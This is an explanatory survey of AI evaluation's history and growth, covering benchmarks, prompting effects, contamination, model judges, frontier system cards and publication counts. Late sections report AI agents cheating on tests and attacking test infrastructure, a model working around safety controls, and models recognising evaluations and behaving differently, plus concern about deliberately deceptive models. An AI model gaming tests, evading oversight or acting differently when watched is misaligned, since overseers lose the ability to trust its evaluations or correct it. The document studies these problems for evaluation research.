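# The rise of AI evaluation after general-purpose AI models: why the field grew and who uses its results

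## What is AI evaluation, and how was it done before general-purpose models?

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring what AI systems can do, how they behave and what effects they have. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems and their societal impact", with the purpose of helping someone decide how to use those systems. This definition excludes research that tries to explain a model's inner workings, but it covers six research traditions. Until about 2020, most evaluation belonged to one of these traditions, benchmarking, and was largely a routine step in machine-learning research. General-purpose models, such as large language models, then appeared. People can use these models for many tasks without training them separately for each one.

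### Basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer has adjusted to fit examples. A system is everything a person uses, including the model, its interface, filters and any other software around it. ChatGPT is a system, and the language model inside it is one component. A score for the model alone may not hold for the whole system.

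The training data are the examples used to fit the model. The test data are other examples, held back to measure how well the model does on cases it was not fitted to. A metric is a rule that turns the model's outputs into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents a task and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. A test set therefore becomes a benchmark only when researchers adopt it. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by score, and researchers call the top score the "state of the art".

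In red teaming, people or other programs deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. They change their approach as they go instead of following a fixed list of questions, and a human usually judges the result. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the system is safe. Evaluation before general-purpose models relied on fixed tests and made little use of red teaming.

### How the older practice worked

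The procedure hardly varied from one subject to another:

1. A funder or competition organiser fixes a task narrow enough to score, such as transcribing recorded sentences.
2. The organiser collects examples, has people write down the right answer to each, and splits the collection into a training part and a test part.
3. Every team trains its model on the same training part, with the answers supplied.
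4. Each team runs its finished model on the test part, whose answers the organiser has kept back.
5. The organiser compares the outputs with the hidden answers, works out the one number that everyone agreed on beforehand, and ranks the teams.

The split is there because a model could memorise every training example and score perfectly on them while being useless on anything new.

Suppose an online shop wants to sort its customer reviews into positive and negative. It draws 11,000 past reviews at random, pays people to label them, trains a classifier on 10,000 and holds back the other 1,000 for testing. The classifier labels 910 of the held-out reviews correctly, an accuracy of 91%. About half of these reviews are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score about 50%. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so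 the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is about 89% to 93%. The shop therefore couldn't confidently rank this classifier above one that got 905 right, but it could rank it above one that got 850. If the shop receives 20,000 reviews a month, it can expect the classifier to mislabel about 1,800 of them and can decide whether that is acceptable.

Very little can go wrong with this inference, because the test matches the job. The shop wants to sort reviews, and the held-out reviews come from the same customers writing about the same goods. If it used the classifier on legal complaints, the 91% would be almost no guide to its accuracy. Burden and colleagues give a similar case, an image classifier for pets, whose maker can reasonably use a benchmark of representative pictures to decide when to release it.

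### From speech contests to ImageNet

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks in pattern recognition to the late 1950s, though in the 1960s and 1970s "benchmark" more often meant a program that a buyer ran on several computers to decide which to buy. AI research as a whole had no agreed tests for its first thirty years. Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct this history from 45 interviews and archival records in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. The field's main American funder was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research agency, which gave elite laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded. One history that Koch and Peterson quote describes a manager gauging progress from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness"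 as grantees presented their work.

Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. When DARPA returned to the field in 1985 with a small budget, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This became known as the common task method, or Common Task Framework. It began as a guard against fraud, according to a conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011).

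Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, organised the first contest in 1987, between Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN Technologies. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, written at the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement institute, sets out the rules. About half of the recorded speech was used for training. The planners had intended to test on 1,200 sentences but used 100, partly because processing took so long. When visitors came to read 30 sentences aloud to the machines, the systems processed only three to five in half an hour. Scoring also required agreed rules. "Hong Kong" counted as one word and "Bering Strait" as two, and a sentence counted as correct only if every word in it was correct.

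The test material was only loosely hidden by later standards. The two teams received the test recordings shortly before the meeting and could score themselves with their own software. Both also had the full list of 2,200 sentences from which the test was drawn. Pallett records that in some cases the grammars, the rules about which word sequences a recogniser would consider, fitted that list, including the test sentences. Pallett also warned that extensive re-use of test material amounts to training on it. Evaluators now use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or answers in training data, and the problem was evidently a concern from the first contest on.

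BBN's entry was a statistical model, and Carnegie Mellon's, in Koch and Peterson's account, was a system of hand-written rules. The statistical model won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively. Koch and Peterson treat this as the moment when benchmarking proved to be a scientific instrument that could settle a dispute years of argument had not. The first result is weak evidence for that claim, because the win was narrow, the test had 100 sentences, and both teams had the sentence list. Most of the support seems to come from the second year's result.

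The method spread quickly. In 1987 the University of California, Irvine, opened a repository of datasets that researchers could download. Ranking algorithms by their test scores became what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the "dataset-as-benchmark paradigm". FERET, a government face-recognition programme, followed in 1993. Few face-recognition algorithms had previously had results on a common set of images, so nobody could compare them properly. Also in 1993, Bell Labs researchers released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

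The most influential of these benchmarks was ImageNet. Deng et al. (2009) presented it in *ImageNet* with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, labelled by online workers the team had recruited. An annual contest ran on a subset of 1,000 categories from 2010 to 2017. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), teams downloaded labelled training images and unlabelled test images, sent their predictions to a server that held the answers, and learned the results when the competition closed. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists 1.2 million training images, 50,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the test. The main measure was the top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a model's five guesses was correct.

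The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto reduced it to 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their entry, AlexNet, was a deep neural network, a model built from many layers of simple connected units. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly the same as that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. Its size was new, at 60 million parameters, and the team trained it on graphics cards made for video games. The vast majority of entrants in 2013 used networks of the same kind, and the best of them reached 11.7%.

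### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language research adopted the same format somewhat later, with a broader aim. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* to reward models that could handle many language tasks at once. It combined nine existing English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. In one task, a real version of the review example, models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 67,000 sentences for training and 1,800 for testing. Teams ran their models on all the test data and uploaded the outputs to a website, which returned a score for each task and an average that determined their place on the leaderboard.

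GLUE was a useful benchmark for little more than a year. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by July 2019 the best model averaged 88.4, above the 87.1 that GLUE's makers had estimated for non-expert humans. Evaluators call this saturation, when top models score so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes them. The paper introduced a replacement, also called SuperGLUE, with eight tasks, most of them new and harder. It limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, to stop teams from fitting their models to the hidden answers by trial and error. The best baseline model scored 71.5 against an estimated 89.8 for humans. SuperGLUE's makers expected this gap to be hard to close, but in January 2021 Microsoft announced a model that had closed it.

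GLUE came with a separate diagnostic set, which experts wrote to test things like negation and quantifiers. On a scale where 0 means guessing, humans scored 0.80 and models scored 0.42. Models were therefore still far behind people on the logic of ordinary sentences in the same summer that their average GLUE score passed the human one.

### Who read the results

Most people who used these scores built AI systems or paid for them. DARPA's managers used them to award grants and to check what the funded work had achieved. Researchers used them to choose between methods, and speed was a large part of the appeal. Raji and colleagues cite an account by the linguist Kenneth Church in which results that had once come twice a year now came every hour. Conference reviewers also used the scores, and Koch and Peterson find that a state-of-the-art score became, over time, necessary but not sufficient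 for publication at the main machine-learning venues.

Sponsors also used competitions to steer other people's research. The US government spent more than $6.5 million on the FERET face-recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Netflix ran a public prize from 2006 to 2009 to get better film recommendations. Both sponsors built the test around a job they wanted done.

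### Early warnings

Researchers criticized benchmarks well before language models, and Raji and colleagues collect several of these complaints. In 1995 the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta objected that chasing benchmark results let researchers publish dull papers about small variations on known algorithms. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that it is often possible to tell which dataset a picture came from, even when the datasets contain the same kind of object, which means that each dataset represents the world differently. A year later Kiri Wagstaff asked whether the many papers on classifying irises and mushrooms had done anything for botany or mycology. Wagstaff also criticized averaging accuracy across tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be fine for classifying irises, but deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or better, and an average of the two has no clear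 meaning.

Koch and Peterson worry that benchmarks narrow research. If researchers need a high score to get published, their safest course is to make small improvements to the current best method. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018, and found that work on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013 while work on rival methods stayed flat. They call the result a monoculture, and its drawbacks include models that are hard to explain and expensive to run. The publication data fit this account, but they would also fit a simpler one in which deep learning was better at the tasks people cared about. Koch and Peterson also attribute part of the change to graphics cards, large datasets and money from Google and Facebook, so it is hard to say how much benchmarks contributed.

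Raji and colleagues question what the scores mean. They compare ImageNet and GLUE to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, because researchers read high scores on them as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Their objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. A test of general ability would need some theory of what that ability consists of and a systematic way of choosing tasks to cover it, which neither benchmark had. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database made for another purpose. About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and roughly 1% each from China and India. SuperGLUE's makers received about 30 proposals after a public call for tasks, and dropped many because of licences, awkward formats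 or high scores by existing models.

The benchmarks were still useful despite these problems. The common task method arose for jobs like transcription, where people can check whether the test resembles the work. A test of "language understanding" has no particular job to be compared with, so a high score can support almost any claim. Companies had already begun to make such claims. Microsoft called its 2021 SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI", and the Chinese search company Baidu had earlier cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better. Raji and colleagues propose keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities with other methods, such as audits, adversarial tests and close analysis of a model's errors.

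## What did general-purpose models change about evaluation?

Under the older procedure, developers started with a task and built a model for it. The company OpenAI reversed that order with GPT-3, a language model it presented in 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. For a particular task, the developers then wrote a few solved examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model), followed by a new case for the model to complete. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. The model's parameters stayed the same whether it was translating French or answering trivia questions.

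An online shop that wants to sort its customer reviews can now paste five labelled examples into a prompt instead of training a model on 10,000. It still needs held-out reviews to measure how often the model is wrong, so its own evaluation hardly changes. Evaluation is harder for the model's developers, because they don't know about the shop or most of the other things customers will do with the model.

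### Someone has to choose the tasks

It is not obvious how to test a model that can attempt almost anything. GPT-3's developers ran it on more than two dozen existing datasets and added some tests of their own, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the SuperGLUE benchmark when given 32 examples of each task, while the best model trained for those tasks had reached 89.0.

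Two other responses were to build broader benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), also from 2020, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. The largest GPT-3 model scored about 44%, compared with 25% for guessing. BIG-bench (2022) has more than 200 tasks from about 450 contributors, but its coverage still depends on what those contributors happened to propose.

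Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, took the opposite approach. Their benchmark, HELM, began with a written scheme of what one could test, so that readers could also see what it left out. The scheme is a grid. Its rows are scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. Its columns are seven kinds of metric:

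- accuracy
- calibration (whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time)
- robustness to changes such as typos
- fairness, for example across dialects
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

With 16 core scenarios, the grid has 112 cells, and the team measured 98 of them. The extra columns revealed problems that accuracy alone did not. For example, one large model from Microsoft and Nvidia was the third most accurate of all on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but it fell to 38.9% when the testers made small changes to the text.

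HELM also documented how uneven testing had been. The team looked up every published result it could find for 30 models from 12 organisations. On average, a model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16, even counting results from different groups under different conditions. The papers introducing Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common, so readers could not use them to compare the two models. HELM raised the average to 96.0% and used the same prompts for every model. This took $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time for the open ones.

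The 96.0% figure measures coverage of a list of scenarios that Liang and colleagues chose themselves, partly for feasibility. All the scenarios were in English. Adding more tests also doesn't show whether they measure what they are meant to measure, which is known as construct validity.

### The score depends on how testers ask

Testers use "elicitation" to mean the prompting, tools and other effort that draw out a model's best performance. It rarely came up when every team trained a model for the test, but it can decide the result when a model is prompted instead. Liang and colleagues found that changing the details of a few-shot prompt could move the same model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. Prompts can have this effect because the model continues the text it is given, so changing the text changes which continuations are likely.

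HELM gave every model five examples and a plain prompt. This makes the comparison even, but it probably understates what some models can do, and the team said that more sophisticated prompting could produce better results. In the same year, Suzgun and colleagues showed how much prompting could improve results. They tested OpenAI's Codex model on 23 hard tasks from BIG-bench, and it beat the average human rater on 5 when asked for the answer directly. The same model beat the average rater on 17 when the examples in the prompt included worked reasoning.

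An agent is a model running in a loop with software that carries out its requests, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results. Testers call this software a scaffold or harness. An agent's score depends on the harness and the amount of computing the tester allowed, as well as on the model.

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model fixes software bugs and has 200 bugs to try it on. The tester must first settle at least three things.

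| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Prompt (3) | a bare instruction; an instruction with a worked example; an instruction to write tests first |
| Tools (4) | none; a command line; a command line and web search; both, plus helper copies of the model |
| Compute budget per bug (5) | 10,000, 50,000, 250,000, 1 million or 5 million tokens (word fragments) |

The 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations give 60 possible scores. Suppose they run from 22% to 71%. Each is defensible because it is the right answer for somebody. A small firm on a cheap subscription should look at a score near the bottom. A security agency should look at the top score, because an attacker can pick the best setup. If a developer advertises 71% and a rival advertises 65% at a tenth of the budget, the two numbers don't show which model is better.

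Reporting the best score of the 60 setups also tends to overstate how good that setup is. With 200 bugs and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error, calculated as for the shop's reviews, is about 3.2 percentage points. If all 60 setups were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would still average between 77% and 78%. The inflation is smaller in practice because the setups are tested on the same bugs, so their errors are correlated. Careful testers avoid it by choosing the setup on one set of bugs and reporting its score on another.

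Public rankings now list settings along with models. In November 2026, Anthropic's model at its maximum setting ranked first out of 74 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, with a score of 65 against a median of 40. It produced 275 million output tokens, against a median of 72.8 million, and each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Some of its lead may come from that extra computation, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much. Cost is also why a tester would rarely run all 60 combinations in the example. At $26.54 an attempt, 60 runs of 200 bugs would cost about $318,000, though the low-budget runs would be much cheaper.

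### A hidden test may not be hidden

In the older contests the organiser handed out the training data, so everyone knew what a model had been trained on. A general-purpose model is trained on a large part of the internet, including pages where researchers post their benchmarks and sites where the questions first appeared. GPT-3's developers tried to remove text that overlapped with benchmarks before training. A bug left some of it in, and training the model again would have cost too much, so the team tried to estimate the effect.

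When models have memorised the same share of a test, contamination raises the scores of weak models most and makes the differences between models look smaller than they are. Let *a* be the share of questions a model could answer without memorising them, and *c* the share it has memorised. If the memorised questions are typical of the rest, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, which is too high by *c*(1 − *a*). With a fifth of the test memorised, a model that would otherwise score 30% gets 44%, and one that would score 90% gets 92%.

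Outsiders can seldom measure *c*, because many developers don't publish their training data. Liang and colleagues wrote that they had a limited understanding of how contaminated the 30 models they evaluated were. Cheating on an open benchmark also takes no special access. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers built "cheating" models by training them on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM.

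Agents have made the problem worse, since a model that can search the web can look for the answers during the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, found agents doing this in its cybersecurity tests. Some guessed at solutions, and others attacked the infrastructure around the test. AISI did not assume intent to deceive, but warned that such behaviour can inflate scores. Keeping the questions off the internet helps with both kinds of leak, but it also means that fewer people can check their quality.

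### Free text needs a judge

A classifier's answer is either "positive" or "negative", and a program can compare it with the label. A general-purpose model writes a summary, a legal memo or a reply to someone in distress, and there are many good ways to write each. Testers can ask people to grade the text, which is slow and expensive. They can write a rubric, a list of points the answer should contain, but someone still has to decide whether each point is there. Or they can give the question, the answer and usually some criteria to another language model and ask it for a score. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge".

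Model judges have spread quickly. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, January 2026) examined 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 3,334 that covered the 30 most common text-generation tasks. Use of model judges had been rising since 2023, and by 2025 more than 40% of papers on dialogue used one. Only 31 papers on machine translation used one in the whole six years.

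The study found much less checking. Only 433 papers used both a model judge and human graders, and 254 of those (59%) explicitly compared the two. The other 179 did not report whether the model agreed with the human grades. Yang and colleagues report that less than 8% of papers made the comparison, but this makes checking look rarer than it was, because the percentage is a share of all 3,334 papers, many of which had no model judge to check.

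Where researchers did compare model judges with human graders, agreement was moderate, with average correlations from 0.35 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Model judges did best on overall quality and poorly on fluency. The disagreement seems to be partly because people and models often grade different things. In dialogue research, human graders mostly rate whether a reply is appropriate and natural, while model judges more often rate whether it is helpful and harmless. When the criteria differ in this way, a model judge is a poor substitute for a human grader, even if it applies its own criteria well.

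Yang and colleagues themselves used language models to classify the kind of evaluation in each paper. Three models read the paper and voted, and a fourth checked the result. People also read 110 of the papers, and the models' final answer on whether a paper used a model judge matched theirs 95% of the time. The study found that this kind of check against human readers is scarce.

### Abilities turn up after training

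Evaluators now have to guess which abilities a model might have and design tests to find them, because a general-purpose model can have an ability before anyone has identified it. OpenAI did not build GPT-3 to do arithmetic, and its developers only learned how well it could add because someone thought to test it. It got every two-digit addition problem right, about 80% of three-digit problems and about a quarter of four-digit ones.

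This makes failures hard to interpret. A fair success shows that a model can solve a problem, but a failure shows only that it didn't with the prompt, tools and amount of computing it was given. Codex scored worse than people on most of the hard BIG-bench tasks until researchers asked it to reason in steps. Underestimating a model's ability to translate means a missed opportunity. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do or enable serious harm, the same mistake could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

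Developers therefore combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of two versions of a model that the company released in September. It covers both human-run and automated tests of biological and chemical risk, including an automated test in which the model designs RNA sequences. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests models from several companies, also combined different kinds of evidence when it judged the research abilities of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that model substantially better at tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on one task, a race to train a small language model, and on what Anthropic had disclosed in a questionnaire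 and an interview.

### What a frontier model's tests contain in late 2026

Anthropic's September report is more than 200 pages long and divides the tests into seven areas. It covers two models, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations.

| Area | What the testers want to know | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Could the model help make weapons, automate AI research or act against its developer? | biology tasks; measures of AI research ability |
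| Cyber | Can it find and exploit flaws in software, and do the safeguards block misuse? | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | How does it handle harmful or sensitive requests? | conversations about self-harm; political bias; elections |
| Agentic safety | Does it refuse malicious jobs and ignore instructions planted in what it reads? | influence campaigns; planted instructions in web pages |
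| Alignment | Does it deceive people, break rules or evade oversight? | an automated audit of its behaviour; SHADE-Arena |
| Model welfare | How does it describe its own situation and preferences? | automated interviews |
| Capabilities | How well does it do useful work? | Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0, HealthBench, Legal Agent Benchmark |

The capabilities chapter alone names more than 30 benchmarks, including a multilingual descendant of MMLU, but it fills only about a fifth of the report. A leaderboard like SuperGLUE's had nothing comparable to most of the other chapters. The format seems fairly settled, at least at Anthropic. The report on the November models, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has its opening chapters in the same order.

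Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the model could do and Fable to learn what the public would get, and each result in the report is labeled with the version tested. The instructions given to a model also affect its behavior. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where safety instructions precede every conversation, than it did without them.

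Some evaluation results don't support a firm conclusion. On a test of running influence campaigns, one model, tested without safeguards, scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seems to be saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones.

The shop's 91% accuracy mattered to the shop, while a test of Fable can inform Anthropic's decisions about whether to release it and with which safeguards, as well as a hospital's or school's decision about whether to use it. These decisions require different information. A hospital might care about an average score on medical questions, but the developer has to care about very rare failures because so many people use the model. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01%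 of the outputs it monitored. At that rate, a test of 1,000 outputs would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case, but a million outputs could contain up to 100.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a speech recogniser in 1987, a current language model can behave differently in a test from how it behaves elsewhere, and current models often detect that a situation looks like a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models in the simulated role of a research assistant at an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. They also studied whether a model can distinguish such a scenario from real use, and whether it tends to do so.

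In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its testing of models before release. In 96% of runs in one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model may have dismissed the idea in some of those runs, or carried on as it would have anyway.

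Anthropic used a stricter measure in its report on Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) summarises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored each test conversation for whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. It had done so in 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

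Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *t* when it treats a situation as a test and at rate *u* when it treats it as real. Let *q* be the share of tests that it recognises as tests, and *r* the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. If nothing else differs, the real rate of misbehaviour exceeds the measured rate by (*q* − *r*)(*u* − *t*). For example, if *q* is 90%, *r* is 10%, *t* is 1% and *u* is 5%, the measured rate is 1.4% and the real rate is 4.6%. If *t* and *u* are equal, there is no gap, however often the model recognises a test. The recognition figures from AISI and Anthropic concern *q*, so they give a reason to worry that test results don't carry over to real use, but they can't show how large the gap is.

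A few people have tried to measure how knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious way to cheat. In some runs the prompt opened with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The effect on Fable 5.2 is large and would make tests too reassuring. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one artificial task and a line picked because it had looked the most telling in earlier work.

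In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was right and in the other if it was wrong. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would otherwise respect.

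These two results are more compatible than they seem. peralice's line mentions a benchmark, but it also reveals that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is close to naming the objective. On this reading, what a model thinks is being tested matters more than whether it notices a test, and the error could be in either direction. Much depends on how comparable Hsu and Arnesen's tests were to the real cases, which is difficult to judge from outside the company.

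Safety researchers worry most about a model that deceives on purpose. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, points out that a model capable of deceiving people and recognising tests could look harmless in every evaluation and act differently once in use. For such a model, *t* would be close to zero and the test results would carry almost no information about *u*. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, partly so that they can repeat a test while changing the model's internal activity. Apollo has an interest in this because it is one of the evaluators that would get the access. But the alternative, comparing tests with real use as Hsu and Arnesen did, requires records of real use, which belong to the developers.

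## How much has evaluation research grown?

Research on AI evaluation has grown quickly since 2021 by almost every available count. The clearest evidence is the number of papers posted each year introducing or updating a test of language models, which rose from 160 in 2022 to 5,277 in 2025. Whether evaluation also makes up a larger share of AI research is harder to tell, because the whole field was growing at the same time. Its share has probably risen at the main AI conferences, but there is much less evidence for this.

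### The NeurIPS track

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a Datasets and Benchmarks Track in 2021 for work that didn't fit the usual paper about a new algorithm. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. Submissions therefore grew 84% from 2023 to 2024, a little short of the yearly doubling that NeurIPS describes through 2024, and only 9.6% from 2024 to 2025.

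The track's chairs took this as a sign that it had "begun to stabilize". One conference track in one year is weak evidence that evaluation research as a whole has stopped growing. Stricter rules in 2025 required authors to put their datasets in a lasting public repository and describe them in a machine-readable format called Croissant, which may have discouraged some from submitting. Authors can also send evaluation papers to the main track or to another conference.

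Submissions to the NeurIPS main track rose by about 38% from 2024 to 2025, even as growth in the datasets track slowed. The main track received 15,671 submissions in 2024, according to Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics, and 21,575 in 2025, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* by the forum user root (2025). For every 100 papers submitted to the main track, the datasets track received 11.6 in 2024 and 9.2 in 2025.

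NeurIPS does not appear to have published a submission count for the 2026 track. A count would be hard to compare with earlier ones because the conference changed the track's scope that year.

### Counting new tests

A broader count shows no plateau. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, searched 1.15 million papers posted between January 2022 and August 2026 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. Wang used a simple classifier to select roughly the most promising 15% of each month's papers, then used a language model to screen their abstracts and the full text of those that still looked relevant. The count included papers that introduced or substantially updated a test that other researchers could reuse on language models or on agents built from them. It excluded papers that only ran existing benchmarks or only proposed a new way of scoring.

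This left 14,767 papers. Wang checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed that 99 belonged, so the method let in few wrong papers. Because the sample included only accepted papers, it can't show how many eligible papers the method missed.

The 2026 data stop in August, so this comparison covers the first eight months of each year. Wang found 1,683 papers in that period of 2024, 3,284 in 2025 and 5,734 in 2026. Growth slowed from 95% to 75%, but the yearly increase rose from about 1,600 papers to 2,450. Over all of 2025, the count rose 93%, while the NeurIPS track grew 9.6%. The flattening therefore seems to have been mostly confined to the track.

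Papers that test agents account for more than a third of the increase between 2024 and 2026. There were 152 of them in the first eight months of 2024 and 1,624 in the same months of 2026. Papers on professional uses also increased quickly, from 51 to 388 in cybersecurity and from 102 to 667 in finance and business. The share of papers on language and communication fell from more than half of the small total in early 2022 to 11% in 2026, though there were far more of them.

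Wang counts papers, so the total may differ from the number of benchmarks, because one paper can present several benchmarks and two papers can describe versions of the same one. The count can also include benchmarks that nobody uses.

Many people who evaluate models compare existing ones on a particular task, often for a journal, and never build a benchmark. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) collected 1,845 publications of this kind, 88% of them journal articles. The yearly count rose from 190 in 2023 to 497 in 2024, fell to 426 in 2025, and reached 732 in 2026 by late November. In 2026 the median publication tested a model released 531 days earlier. Developers have usually replaced a model by then, so this part of the literature can grow a lot while providing little information about the models people can buy today.

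### Volume or share?

Language-model research grew very fast over the same years. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer-science conferences. It found 503 papers related to large language models in 2019 and 7,109 in 2024.

| Year | Submissions to the track (NeurIPS) | Papers with new or updated tests (Wang) | Studies comparing models (*When Technology Outruns Science*) | All language-model papers at 77 conferences (Xia and colleagues) |
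|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 160 | – | 2,027 |
| 2023 | 987 | 861 | 190 | 3,854 |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 2,735 | 497 | 7,109 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 5,277 | 426 | – |
| 2026 | – | 5,734 (to August) | 732 (to 28 November) | – |

Between 2023 and 2024 the number of language-model papers rose by 84%, while the number introducing or updating a test more than tripled. Evaluation may therefore have become a larger part of language-model research, but its share can't be calculated by dividing one count by the other. One column covers papers that a conference accepted, often months after the work was done, and the other covers anything that researchers posted online.

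Xia and colleagues also grouped the papers by topic, and evaluation is among the ten largest topics at all three language-technology conferences they examined. These rankings pool six years of papers, so they can't show whether evaluation has risen in rank.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measure of the share of papers that are about benchmarks. The researchers gathered more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences in machine learning, vision, language and related fields, and used a language model to extract what each one was about. Benchmark papers rose from 10.07% of the total in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025. Multiplying these shares by the yearly totals gives about 1,700 benchmark papers in 2022 and 3,300 in 2025. That is nearly double, while the number of all papers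 rose by only 7%.

The 2025 data are incomplete, which could distort the result if the missing conferences publish few benchmark papers, but this is unlikely to reverse it. If the full 2025 total matched 2024's 25,538 papers and none of the missing papers were about benchmarks, benchmark papers' share would still be 12.9%.

So the share of benchmark papers at AI conferences has very probably risen along with their number. No source establishes whether evaluation takes up a larger share of language-model research. The rise that Xue and colleagues found could be partly because more AI research is now about language models, if benchmarks are more common in that work than in other AI research. Benchmark papers are only one part of evaluation research, and none of these studies tracks the share of audits, red teaming or user studies.

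### Many benchmarks, uneven attention

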